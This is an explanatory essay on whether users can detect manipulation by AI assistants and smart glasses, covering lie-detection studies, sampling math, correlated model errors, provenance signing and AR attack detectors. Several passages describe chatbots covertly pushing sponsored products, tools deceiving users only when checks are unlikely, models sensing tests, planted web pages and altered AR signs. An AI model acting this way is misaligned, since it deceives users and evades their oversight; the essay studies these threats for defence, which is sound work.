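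Chatbots do better when researchers ask them about specific falsehoods. NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots and search engines on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. These findings favour chatbots, but debunking a known story is easier than summarising this morning's news, for which there may be few reliable sources.

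None of these tests measured how many mistakes an ordinary reader would catch. The mistakes were found by professional journalists, who were assigned to check every answer and had time to do it. A reader who knew the story well enough to spot the mistakes would have had little reason to ask an AI about it.

### Are people better at catching human liars?

People are not very good at detecting lies either. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. Without training or special aids, the judges told lies from truths correctly 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

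That 54% isn't comparable to the 22.3% of book buyers who noticed bias. The judges in lie-detection studies knew that some statements were lies and had to judge each one, so guessing alone would get half right. Nobody told the book buyers to look for anything until they had finished. Danry's first experiment is somewhat closer to the lie-detection studies because people judged every headline, but they judged the headlines, not the honesty of the system explaining them.

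The lack of a face or voice in a text answer probably makes little difference to whether people catch a lie, because faces are poor guides. Bond and DePaulo found that people judged lies more accurately when they could hear the speaker than when they could only see the speaker. In the video experiments by Navajas Fernández and colleagues, hiding a speaker's face behind an avatar didn't measurably reduce accuracy. Readers who have only the words may even pay more attention to whether they make sense, which was the one thing that helped in the headline study.

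But deception may be harder to detect from the wording when a machine writes it. A human liar has to invent a story while remembering the true one, and may hesitate or contradict himself, whereas a model can write a false explanation as fluently as a true one. Danry and colleagues found no significant differences between their honest and deceptive explanations in length, emotional tone, reading level or subjectivity. The length of the book-selling chatbots' descriptions did provide a clue to their intent, but that clue shrank by more than half when the chatbots had instructions to hide it.

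The human figures also come from studies in which often about half of the statements were lies. A commercial assistant would presumably lie much less often. Suppose one answer in a hundred is a lie, and a user is as good at spotting lies as Bond and DePaulo's judges. Out of 10,000 answers, she would doubt 47 of the 100 lies and 3,861 (39%) of the 9,900 honest answers, so only about 1.2% of her doubts would be right. She would soon learn to ignore her doubts, which would be sensible for most answers.

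Outside the laboratory, people seldom catch liars by watching or listening closely. In *How People Really Detect Lies* (2002), Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked students how they had discovered a lie. Most had found out later, from other people, physical evidence or a confession. Someone who enjoys a book a chatbot recommended may never come across such evidence that the recommendation was slanted.

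## Under what conditions could a user detect manipulation?

If people mostly discover lies through outside evidence, someone who gets all their evidence through one tool will struggle to detect manipulation by that tool. In 2000, the philosopher Jonathan Vogel illustrated the problem with a driver called Roxanne, who believes her car's fuel gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes how she tries to find out. When the gauge reads "full", she notes the reading and, because she believes the gauge, also notes that the tank is full. She counts the match as a success, and after many matches she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

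Roxanne's gauge happens to work, but a gauge stuck on "full" would have had the same perfect record. The philosopher Barnett stresses that she has no other information about the tank, since she can't see inside it or remember whether she filled it recently. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, calls this kind of reasoning "no-lose" because it can support a claim but can never count against it. A shopper would learn as little by asking her AI glasses whether they are honest. As Thomas Reid pointed out in the 18th century, an honest man and a liar would both answer yes to that question.

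Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, named this problem and argued that it affects our own senses too, because any track record of the senses depends on the senses at some point. Someone who believes there is a goldfinch outside the window could check with a camera, but somebody would then have to look at the photographs.

Alston thought such a record could still justify trusting them. In his view, a person who sees a goldfinch is justified in believing it is there as long as she has no strong reason to think otherwise. She doesn't first have to show that her eyes are reliable, so she can accept each entry in the record and generalise from them. The record can't persuade someone who truly doubts her eyes, because she would doubt every entry too. Alston later conceded that people could defend crystal balls in the same way. If crystal-ball gazing is reliable, people can use its own record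 to show this, so the argument doesn't help anyone tell good sources from bad ones.

In 2002, Stewart Cohen objected that views like Alston's make knowledge too easy. On such views, someone who sees a table that looks red can know that it is red. Since a red table isn't a white table under red lights, she could apparently also conclude, just by looking, that the lighting isn't misleading her. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* quotes Cohen as calling it "very implausible" that he could answer his son's doubts about the table this way. This reasoning sounds even worse when applied to AI glasses. If the glasses report no warning on a box, the user would conclude that the box has no warning, and therefore that the glasses aren't hiding one.

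The obvious remedy, requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it, would leave us knowing nothing. Nobody can establish that a source is reliable without some facts to compare it with, and those facts have to come from a source too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that most philosophers would rather accept knowledge that comes too easily than accept this requirement.

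One solution is to trust a source by default. Crispin Wright argued in 2004 that we are entitled to rely on our senses without evidence of their reliability, because inquiry can't start otherwise. In *Easy knowledge* (2005), a reply to Cohen, Peter Markie also accepts that people can learn from a source before they know it is reliable. Duncan Pritchard responded that Wright's argument gives us a practical reason to trust our senses but no reason to think they are accurate.

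Trusting our eyes by default is easier to defend than trusting the glasses by default. Wright's argument depends on our having no alternative to our senses, but the shopper can take her glasses off. A good reason for doubt also cancels default trust, and the doubted source's own assurances can't restore it. Evidence that the maker sells favourable descriptions would be a good enough reason, though a vague worry about advertising may not be.

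Suppose all of a person's evidence came through a pair of glasses. Random faults would produce contradictions that she could notice, but a consistent lie would not. She would have the same experiences with honest glasses as with consistently dishonest ones, so she couldn't tell from them which pair she was wearing. If she started out 90% confident that the glasses were honest, she should still be 90% confident after a thousand consistent readings.

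No product is in this position yet. The shopper can still ask a pharmacist, and the pill will have its effects whatever the glasses showed her. How much these other sources help depends on how she uses them.

### An independent check, made at random

The shopper needs an independent channel, which is a way of learning the same fact that doesn't pass through the tool or share its faults or owner. For example, she could ask a pharmacist to read the box. She can't do this for everything, so she has to check a sample.

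Suppose the glasses give her *n* reports, a share *q* of them are false, and she checks a share *c* at random. Checking a false report exposes it with probability *s*. The chance that she exposes any one report as false is *q* × *c* × *s*, so the chance that she exposes at least one is 1 − (1 − *qcs*)ⁿ.

If 2% of 1,000 reports are false, and a user checks 5% of the 1,000 with a method that detects false reports 90% of the time, she has about a 59% chance of exposing at least one. On average, only one of her 50 checks concerns a false report. To have a 95% chance, she would need about 3,300 reports, which would take eleven months at ten reports a day.

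She can do much better by checking where someone would benefit from deceiving her. Suppose the glasses read 100 medicine labels, and all 20 false reports are among them. If she spends her 50 checks on a random half of the labels, her chance of exposing at least one lie is above 99.9%. This takes no more work than before, but she has to guess correctly what someone would want to lie about.

She can't tell from a single false report whether it was an error or deception, but she might be able to from a pattern. If honest mistakes favoured the seller half the time, five of them would all favour the seller only about 3% of the time. But at her original rate of checking, she would need an average of about 5,600 reports to catch five false ones.

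Users could detect manipulation much faster by pooling their results. If 100 users each received 1,000 reports and checked only five of them at random, they would together expose about nine false reports on average. This works only if the glasses mislead everyone, and the models trained by Williams and colleagues didn't. If the glasses misled only two of the 100 users, the group's chance of exposing any false reports would fall to about 16%.

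### Checks that the tool can't predict

These calculations assume that she is as likely to check a false report as a true one. If she checks false reports only a tenth as often as true ones, her 59% chance of exposing one falls to about 9%, even though she still makes about 50 checks.

Smart glasses could easily be designed to give accurate descriptions only when the user can check them. The camera can show that a friend who could read a product's label is standing beside her, and location data can show that she is in her own kitchen, where she knows every product. The software could use either signal to decide when to mislead her. Some AI models can already detect when someone is testing them.

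If a company trains its model on user complaints, the training will remove only the lies that users catch. The remaining lies will mostly concern things that users don't check, even if nobody intended that result.

Checking the same things out of habit has a similar weakness. A blind user who only checks the colour of a driver's shirt would never catch a lie about medicine.

The best defence is to choose what to check after hearing the report, by a method the tool can't observe or predict. For example, a user wearing AI glasses could toss a coin in her pocket after each report about a medicine and ask the pharmacist to confirm the report if the coin lands on heads. She shouldn't use the glasses to call the pharmacist, since that would reveal which report she was checking. This method doesn't work for reports that can't be checked later. If the glasses describe a stranger's expression, the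 stranger may have walked away before the coin lands.

### Alarms worth heeding

A user could also rely on an alarm, such as detection software or her own sense that something is off. Suppose that 1% of reports are false, and that the alarm goes off for 90% of the false reports and 5% of the true ones. Such an alarm would be far better at spotting lies than people are unaided. Out of 10,000 reports, it would catch 90 of the 100 false ones but also go off for 495 of the 9,900 true ones, so only about 15% of its alarms would be right.

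Reducing false alarms matters more here than catching the few lies that are still missed. Even if every lie set off an alarm, only about 17% of alarms would be correct at the same false-alarm rate. For half the alarms to be correct at the original sensitivity, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%.

A second test can also help. If the user runs another test with the same error rates on every report the first one flags, and the two tests' errors are independent, a report flagged by both is false about 77% of the time.

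If a check reliably exposes a lie, an alarm that is right 15% of the time is worth checking whenever believing the lie would be more than about 6.5 times as bad for the user as making the check. A medicine warning that a pharmacist can confirm in a minute clearly meets this condition, but a film recommendation probably doesn't. She may get used to false alarms about films and then ignore one about medicine, especially since people who notice something odd tend to blame a bug.

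### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Asking a second AI tool is the easiest check to automate, but it works well only if the two tools make errors independently. Suppose each tool is wrong 10% of the time on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a box carries a warning. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so only about 1% of the answers they agree on are wrong.

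Now suppose the second tool repeats 60% of the first one's mistakes. Both are then wrong in 6% of cases and right in 86%, so about 6.5% of the answers they agree on are wrong. That is only about a third lower than the 10% error rate the user started with.

Real models share mistakes more often on some tasks than on others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On another with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

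The 60% on that leaderboard differs from the 60% in the calculation because it measures only how often two models agree when both are wrong. The calculation also needs to include how often the second model is wrong when the first is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that, across 15 recent models, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mixture of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. If two models were each wrong 10% of the time, correlations of this size would mean that the second was wrong in about half the cases where the first was. On yes-or-no questions, 5% to 6% of the answers they agreed on would then be wrong, which is not far from the pessimistic figure above.

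Switching to another company's model didn't help much in these tests. On the harder test, the correlation was 0.40 for models from the same company and 0.38 for models from different companies. All 15 models failed on 16 of the 480 questions in one set and 6 of the 200 in the other, or about 3% of each. These counts are small, so the true rate could be quite different.

Adding models soon stops helping. According to *Odds Law* (2026), a panel of *N* voters with a correlation of *γ* between any two is worth *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*γ*) independent voters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between different models when they made rough numerical estimates. At that level, 30 estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones. Larger models may do better, but three models with a correlation of 0.42, the middle of Chen's range,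 would still be worth only about 1.6.

A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a user who saw 15 answers wouldn't have known which one to believe. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Second opinions are probably more useful as an alarm than as a vote, with any disagreement prompting the user to check an independent source.

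Some evidence is more encouraging. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different companies solve the same problems separately and found that their agreement was a good sign that an answer was right. The four never all gave the same wrong answer on two sets of competition mathematics, but they did on 3% of questions in a graduate science test and 14% in a general knowledge test. The panel's most common answer on that last test was right only 46% of the time, so a more capable panel would probably share fewer errors.

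Liu's explanation is that wrong answers differ from each other, while right ones match. A mathematics problem has endless wrong answers, whereas a yes-or-no question has only one. A user comparing tools can therefore ask each one to read out the exact wording of a warning, since two invented wordings are unlikely to match. This check fails if both tools omit the warning, because their readings will still agree.

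Letting models consult documents doesn't necessarily make them more independent of each other, because they may all use the same documents. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that panels of three models gave the same wrong answer to medical questions slightly more often when given retrieved documents. Planted web pages could similarly lead every assistant that finds them to the same wrong answer.

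Some reported correlations are also too high. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an error correlation of 0.77 for three companies' older models on 568 forecasting questions. Each error is the model's forecast minus the actual outcome. Because the outcome is the same for every model, their errors would be correlated even if their forecasts were unrelated.

Most of this evidence also comes from text, while glasses work from images. *SEAM* (2025) gave models the same problems in both forms. Models from different companies agreed on 64% to 75% of the text versions and on considerably fewer of the image versions. Overall agreement doesn't show whether the models share fewer mistakes on images or simply make more mistakes.

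Two models may make more similar mistakes than a person and a model do. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes a procedure that accepts a decision as soon as a person and a machine, judging separately, agree on it. To use this procedure, the shopper could ask the pharmacist what the box says before mentioning what the glasses reported.

These studies all measured unintentional errors. Whether two tools deceive a user in the same way depends more on who influences them, and a seller could pay both of the companies that make them.

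### What must being caught cost?

Detection deters a company from lying only if its expected loss from being caught exceeds its expected gain from getting away with it. With the figures above, the user checks 5% of reports, and each check has a 90% chance of exposing a lie, so she catches a given lie with probability 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. The company keeps its gain the other 95.5% of the time. To deter lying, the loss from being caught must therefore be at least 0.955 / 0.045, or about 21, times the gain from an undetected lie.

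If skipping a warning earns the company ten cents, losing a little over $2 each time a user catches it would make skipping unprofitable. A customer who returns a $300 pair of glasses would be more than enough. But if a false recommendation earns a $50 commission, the loss has to exceed $1,060, and no customer can impose that by returning glasses that cost $799 or less. It would take a fine, a lawsuit or a scandal that drives away other customers.

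Lies are harder to deter when they can be excused as errors. If users attribute nine out of ten of the lies they catch to a bug, the company is penalized for only 0.45% of its lies, and the penalty must be more than 200 times the gain to deter lying. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can show that a false report was deception rather than error. Punishing all false reports would avoid this problem, but it would also punish companies for honest errors, such as those caused by glare, and might discourage them from making tools for blind people, who have the most to gain.

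The threat of fines or lost customers also won't deter some deceivers. An anonymous intruder who plants false web pages has no customers to lose. Fines can't deter a model that learned in training to mislead people, but they would give its maker a reason to look for the problem, unless the maker could avoid them by not knowing about it.

### Learning from a biased informant

The conditions discussed so far require the user to catch lies after the fact. Economists have also studied what a listener can learn from someone whose interests she knows differ from her own, even if she never catches a lie.

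In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed "cheap talk", messages that the speaker can send without penalty and the listener can't verify. Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and a shopper wants an accurate estimate. Her assistant knows the quality but does better if her estimate is 10 points too high. If she believed the exact numbers it reported, the assistant would add 10 to each one. She would then learn to subtract 10, and it would have to exaggerate more.

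Vague messages can still be credible. In the most informative stable outcome, the assistant tells her only whether the quality is below or above 30, and she estimates 15 or 65. When the quality is exactly 30, the assistant would like her to believe 40, which is equally far from both estimates, so it gains nothing by switching messages. If the bias were 2 points, the assistant could credibly distinguish five ranges of quality instead of two. With a bias of 25 points or more, she can learn nothing from the assistant.

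In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener loses information, but the assistant doesn't fool her on average, because she knows its bias and allows for it. In the book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most people didn't suspect that their chatbot was biased. The model is therefore a better guide to what disclosure could achieve than to what happens without it. It also suggests that if an assistant is heavily biased, even a user who knows its exact bias would do best to ignore its recommendations.

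The outlook is much better when informants can prove what they say. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Paul Milgrom showed that sellers who can withhold information but can't falsify it may end up revealing everything. Suppose products score from 1 to 10 on safety and each seller can prove its score. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would assume the average of 5.5, so sellers with a 6 or more would disclose. Buyers would then assume an average of 3 for the silent sellers, so those with a 4 or 5 would disclose too. This continues until only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain by disclosing.

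The shopper can use this reasoning by asking her glasses for a close-up of the warnings panel and treating a failure to show it as bad news. But this works only if she knows the glasses could have shown it. If the camera sometimes can't read small print, a failure is much weaker evidence, and dishonest glasses could falsely report glare. The reasoning also depends on the close-up being hard to fake.

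*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that several biased informants can be better than one, even when none of them can prove anything. Suppose the shopper wants to know how well a painkiller works and how risky it is. One assistant has a reason to exaggerate how well it works but no reason to mislead her about the risk. Another has a reason to exaggerate the risk but no reason to mislead her about how well it works. She can get the truth about both by asking the first only about the risk and the second only about how well the painkiller works.

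This requires her to know which way each assistant leans, and it fails if both lean the same way, as they might if the painkiller's seller sponsored both. Two tools with unrelated faults can still have the same sponsor, so a user choosing a second opinion has reason to ask who pays for it as well as which model it uses.

### Would more sensors make lying harder?

A more hopeful online essay, *The Erosion of Secrecy Under AI-Enhanced Surveillance*, argues that every real event leaves traces in many places and that these traces fit together. Someone who invents an event has to make it consistent with all the traces that real events have left. By this argument, fewer lies can go undetected as phones and doorbell cameras record more of the world and AI gets better at comparing the recordings.

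The argument is plausible for facts that leave many records. Suppose ten other devices have recorded the same pharmacy shelf, and each recording has a 20% chance of exposing a lie about it. If the recordings are independent, there is only about an 11% chance that none of them exposes the lie. A false reading of a common medicine's label would be especially likely to be exposed, because identical boxes are in thousands of homes.

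The essay acknowledges that this depends on two assumptions. Checking a fact has to be much easier than inventing a consistent lie, and control of the sensors has to remain spread among many owners. The first assumption probably fails for private and fleeting events, such as a conversation that only the shopper's own glasses recorded. The second is already doubtful for glasses, since Meta makes about four-fifths of them by Omdia's count. Ten recordings that pass through one company's software may amount to a single source if that company is deceiving the user.

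Somebody also has to compare these records. If the shopper asks an AI assistant to do it, she has to trust that assistant too. She would be better off only if the assistant had a different owner and she sometimes checked its conclusions.

The essay predicts that people with power will still try to manipulate others, but will care less about what others believe is true and more about what others think is important. They would compete to decide which facts appear first and what words describe them. This fits the book experiment, where chatbots sold sponsored books partly by neglecting the other books.

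The checks described above work badly against a tool that manipulates without saying anything false. Its *q* is zero, so the formula gives no chance of exposing it, however often the user checks. A second tool may confirm every statement, and penalties for false statements don't apply.

Random checks can expose omissions if the user examines the original material instead of the tool's statements. If a recap omits one important message out of forty, reading five of the forty at random gives her a 12.5% chance of finding it. She would have to read twenty for a 50% chance, and the recap would then save her little time.

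She could also count how often the tool favours each option. Suppose an assistant compares two equally good brands 100 times and should mention each first about half the time. If it is unbiased, it has only about a 3% chance of mentioning the sponsor's brand first 60 or more times, but an 18% chance of doing so 55 or more times. She would therefore need far more comparisons to be sure of a smaller bias. The chance of 550 or more out of 1,000 is below 0.1%, but few people ask for that many comparisons.

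A user can detect whether an assistant favors one of two brands by counting how often it mentions each one first, because a fair assistant would mention each first half the time. There is no such standard for a summary of the day's news, since two honest editors would choose different stories.

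## Can anyone outside the system prove that it shows the world faithfully?

Users seldom notice when a tool is slanted, so it would help if someone outside the system could vouch for it. Suppose a shopper looks at a box of painkillers through a pass-through headset, and an assistant in the headset describes the box aloud. Light from the box reaches a camera sensor, software turns the sensor's readings into a picture, a model on a server describes the picture, and a display shows her the box. Engineers can prove a good deal about the sensor and about which software the server runs, but much less about the description she hears and the display she sees.

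### Signing a picture at capture

A provenance record is signed data about where a picture came from and how it was changed. Most camera makers that offer such records follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose supporters include Adobe, Google and the BBC.

The camera first computes a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered even one pixel, and then uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* describes how cameras keep this key in secure hardware. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and a certificate shows which company vouches for that key. When someone edits the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds an entry about the edit and signs the new version. A viewer can then follow the entries back to the camera.

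A valid signature proves that someone or something with the key signed the picture, and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove anything about what happened before the signature.

The chain of entries breaks easily. Biometric Update's *ZCAM app brings cryptographic proof to photos for KYC, fraud use cases* notes that people can lose the record by taking a screenshot or moving the file. Professional software can lose it too. PetaPixel's *Photo Mechanic to Support C2PA, Giving Photographers Proof of Authorship* (2026) reports that the makers of Photo Mechanic, a program that many press photographers use, were still working in February on a version that keeps the chain intact. They also complained that most cameras that sign pictures don't add a trustworthy timestamp.

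Almost no pictures online have a record, so a picture stripped of its record doesn't look false, and Khaleej Times' *Can Apple’s new iPhone feature detect celebrity deepfakes?* (2026) rightly warns readers not to treat a missing record as a sign of fakery. Records that mark only AI images can mislead people. Google cites research on the "implied truth effect", in which people who see labels on some AI images wrongly assume that unlabelled images are real. In 2025, Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones added a record only when a photo contained AI edits, according to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025). Google's Pixel 10 instead adds one to every JPEG photo its camera app takes. This seems the better policy, because a missing record can suggest fakery only once genuine pictures normally have one.

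Leica and Nikon began adding C2PA to cameras in 2022, and Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024. Sony's version covers still photographs but not video. In May, Canon began offering news organisations a C2PA system for two of its cameras (Canon, 2026). No AI glasses appear to sign what they capture yet.

### Genuine signatures on false pictures

These systems have already failed in ways that would mislead anyone who relied on the signature alone. In 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a user got it to sign an image from another source. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) published an AI-generated picture that a C2PA checking tool accepts as an unedited photograph from the Pixel camera app, which has the highest security rating the C2PA programme currently gives.

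Most cameras sign a picture only after it has travelled from the sensor to the main processor. PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos* (2026) explains that a skilled attacker could swap in a false picture on the way, and the processor would sign it. Researchers at ETH Zurich have built a sensor chip that signs its own data to prevent this, but manufacturers would have to redesign their sensors to use the idea.

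Apple built signing into the main camera sensor of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, released in September 2026. Photographers have to switch on the feature, called Reference Image mode, which doesn't follow the C2PA standard. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains that each sensor generates its own key in the factory and never releases the secret half. In this mode, the sensor restarts in a state where its own software can't alter the pixels, and signs the raw readings before they leave the chip. According to Apple (2026), the phone's security processor signs the few details that come from elsewhere, such as the zoom. Apple calls the resulting file a secure digital negative.

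Apple also uses its own signed timestamps to limit when a photo could have been taken, because the phone's owner could change its clock. The phone collects a timestamp from Apple every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one, so the photo must have been taken after it. The phone requests another after the shot, so the photo must have been taken before that one. The gap between the two can be long if the phone is offline. Engadget's *Here's how the iPhone 18 Pro's Apple Reference Image tech works* adds that if the first timestamp fails its check, Apple falls back on March 31, 2026 as the earliest possible time, because the mode didn't exist before then.

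Apple planned for forgeries as well. A neural network checks whether each negative has the characteristics of data from a real Apple sensor, and Apple can revoke a single picture or every picture from one sensor. Apple keeps the network's workings private. Gregory, who has worked on trustworthy cameras for fifteen years and was briefed by Apple before the launch, thinks this is right because publishing them would help forgers. But it means outsiders have to trust Apple about how well the check works.

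A sensor can also faithfully record something false. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the problem of someone photographing a screen. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud check looks for this. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* claims to verify that the subject was three-dimensional and not a picture on a screen. That would help, but not against a seller who prints a box without the warning about blood thinners and photographs it.

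Felix Franke, who helped develop the ETH Zurich chip, has argued that it barely matters whether the people and technology that process and transmit the data are trustworthy. That may be true of everyone who handles the file after it is signed, but it still matters whether the person pointing the camera is trustworthy. A signed photograph of the front of the shopper's box would be authentic but would leave out the warning on the back.

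This technology lets a photographer convince strangers that a picture came from a camera, but the shopper wants to know whether her headset is showing and telling her what its camera saw. Signed pictures could help her afterwards if the headset kept signed copies of its raw camera frames along with its descriptions. If a warning was legible in a frame but missing from the description, glare couldn't have been the reason. Such evidence would make it harder for a company to pass off deception as an honest mistake, but keeping it would create a permanent record of everything and everyone the shopper looked at.

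### Which software handled the picture?

Software turns raw sensor readings into a viewable picture by filling in the colours, correcting for the lens and compressing the file. Someone who controlled that software could alter the picture after the sensor signed the readings. Apple does this processing on Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers it built for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone.

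Private Cloud Compute relies on attestation, which is cryptographic proof that a device or server is running a particular piece of software. Before the phone sends any data, the server has to provide a signed hash of its software. The phone compares the hash with a public log, described in Faq-mac's *Entender la nueva "Imagen de referencia" de Apple* (2026), a Spanish translation of Apple's paper. Apple adds every version it puts into service to the log, and the log's design lets outsiders detect any attempt to remove or change an entry. If the server's software isn't in the log, the phone doesn't send its data.

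Apple also publishes the programs. In *Apple Reference Image*, Tsai (2026) quotes Apple's assurance that experts "can examine the software that does the work" of processing. Apple has also released source code for key parts of Private Cloud Compute, and a tool that lets anyone run the server software on a recent Mac.

This proves which software handled the data, but not that the software shows the data faithfully. How much that limit matters depends on what the software does. Correcting for a lens takes a fixed set of operations, so an expert who reads the code can tell whether it could erase a line of small print. An AI model that describes the picture consists of billions of numbers, and no one can tell from reading them whether the model skips one seller's warnings, even if the company publishes them all and proves that the server was using exactly those numbers. If the company had written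 a rule to skip the warnings into the model's instructions, an expert might find it, but only if the instructions were part of the published software. The company could instead send them separately with each request.

Attestation does make it much harder to deceive someone by secretly giving them different software. If every phone communicates only with software listed in the same public log, Apple can't secretly give one journalist a special version, because it would have to publish that version where anyone could find it. But the published software could still answer her differently from other people because of what she asked or what it knew about her.

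The user also still has to trust the hardware that produces the proof and the phone that checks it, both of which Apple designs. The developers in InfoQ's report objected that photographers' anonymity also depends on Apple's cloud. Engadget explains that Apple keeps a private record of which sensor took which picture, in a service that can't see the pictures. In June 2026, Apple announced that it would also run Private Cloud Compute in Google's data centres, with Nvidia's help. Attestation reduces how much the user has to trust the data centre's owner, but a flaw in another company's equipment could now undermine the proof.

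Meta makes most AI glasses, so its servers matter more to the typical wearer than Apple's. If Meta ran its assistant in a similar way, experts could check whether the published software had a separate path for sponsored products, but they would learn little about the model itself.

### Comparing the display with the camera

Even if the sensor and server are sound, the headset could still display something false. Researchers have tried to detect this with software that compares the camera's raw view with what the wearer sees.

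*Detecting Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality* (Xiu and Gorlatova, 2025) describes a detector of this kind, VIM-Sense. It takes one raw image and one image with virtual content, and a text-reading program extracts the words from both. The detector then sends the images and words to a multimodal model, which has to describe the real scene and what the headset added, and consider how the addition might affect a viewer. The model then answers yes or no to whether the addition could mislead or harm the user.

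The researchers tested it on 452 pairs of short videos showing 202 scenes. In 241 pairs, the virtual content changed the meaning of the scene. For example, it changed a motorway exit number from 3 to 8, or "traces of nuts" on a food label to "traces of milk". The other 211 pairs, often of the same scenes, had harmless virtual content, such as a label changed to "nut ingredients". The team filmed 307 of the pairs by pointing a phone at pictures on a monitor and 145 in real places with a Quest 3 headset.

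They also checked their labels with volunteers. According to the full paper, 26 people rated 40 pairs each, and their agreement with the labels averaged 4.53 out of 5. A short companion paper, Xiu's *Toward Safe, Trustworthy and Realistic Augmented Reality User Experience* (2025), reports 18 volunteers instead. The volunteers saw the raw and altered videos together and knew what they were looking for, so their agreement shows that the labels make sense, but not that a wearer would have noticed the alterations.

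VIM-Sense classified 88.94% of the pairs correctly when it used GPT-4o. It was best at spotting replaced phrases (95.16%) and worst at spotting added symbols or objects (77.42%). The choice of model mattered far more than the text-reading program. Without that program, GPT-4o still classified 86.95% correctly. The full system scored 75% with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 54.65% with a small open-source model, which is barely better than calling every pair an attack. All three models are old by late 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

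The result also depended on what the researchers told the model about the user. Their standard prompt described someone who knows she is looking at virtual content and "is not so easy to be fooled". They tried removing that last sentence, then telling the model that the user was easy to fool.

| What the prompt assumed about the user | Attacks caught (of 241) | False alarms (of 211) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
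| Not easily fooled | 215 | 24 | 88.94% |
| No statement either way | 212 | 41 | 84.51% |
| Easily fooled | 228 | 125 | 69.47% |

When assuming a vulnerable user, the detector caught 13 more attacks but also raised 101 more false alarms, flagging more than half of the harmless pairs. The alarm would therefore be least useful to the people who most need protection. The researchers also compared the prompts on the same 452 pairs they used to measure accuracy, so the figure for the best prompt may be slightly too high.

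Even the standard prompt raised false alarms on 11% of harmless pairs. More than half of the test videos contained an attack, but if only 1% of real views did, about 7% of the alarms would be correct. The detector is also slow, taking an average of 7.17 seconds to answer after the user pressed a button in 30 trials on a phone. That delay would be acceptable for the shopper at a pharmacy shelf but too long for a driver approaching an exit.

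Detectors can be faster when their task is simpler. Xiu's paper describes ViDDAR, which only looks for virtual content that covers something important. It uses a model to identify the important objects in a scene, then measures how much of each the overlay hides. It classified up to 92.15% of 306 image pairs correctly in about half a second, and on a Quest 3 headset it can make the obstructing overlay transparent. It would catch a label covering a warning, but it isn't designed to catch a small change to the warning's wording.

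Another approach compares the view with a stored description of how the place should look. *Perception Graph for Cognitive Attack Reasoning in Augmented Reality*, by Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025), describes software that lists the objects in a scene, gives more weight to important ones such as hazard signs, and measures how far their meaning has moved from the stored version. It flagged all three attacks in a demonstration with an agricultural drone. The suggested threshold is two standard deviations above the normal score. If normal scores follow a bell curve, about 2% of harmless frames would cross it, which at one frame per second would mean more than one false alarm a minute. The software also needs an accurate description of the place made before the attack, which a farm could store but a shopper in an unfamiliar town wouldn't have.

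### Who runs the detector?

All of these detectors protect against a deceptive app, but only if the headset itself can be trusted. VIM-Sense needs the raw camera image, which the headset supplies. A headset maker that wanted to hide a warning could remove it from that image too, and the detector would find two matching pictures and report no problem. VIM-Sense also sent its images to OpenAI's servers, so another company would see whatever the wearer checked and would decide what counted as misleading.

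A sensor that signed its own data, as the iPhone's does, would stop the maker's software from passing off a doctored image as raw. But the shopper can't check a cryptographic signature by eye, so software has to check it and show her a tick. If the tick appears on the headset's display, the headset can draw it whether or not the check succeeded, so she would need to see the result on another company's device. Provenance records have the same problem. A picture's signature can survive passing through untrusted computers, but she still depends on the computer that displays the picture to show her whether it did.

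*Researchers warn of visual attacks in Augmented Reality*, from heise online, suggests a simpler idea, a "reality button" that hides everything virtual. The article describes a demonstration in which Xiu and Gorlatova had people steer a toy car through a miniature city while a headset altered the signs. The headset changed a hospital's sign to "Hotel", and in one trial two of three people went the wrong way without noticing. A reality button would have let them see the signs unaltered.

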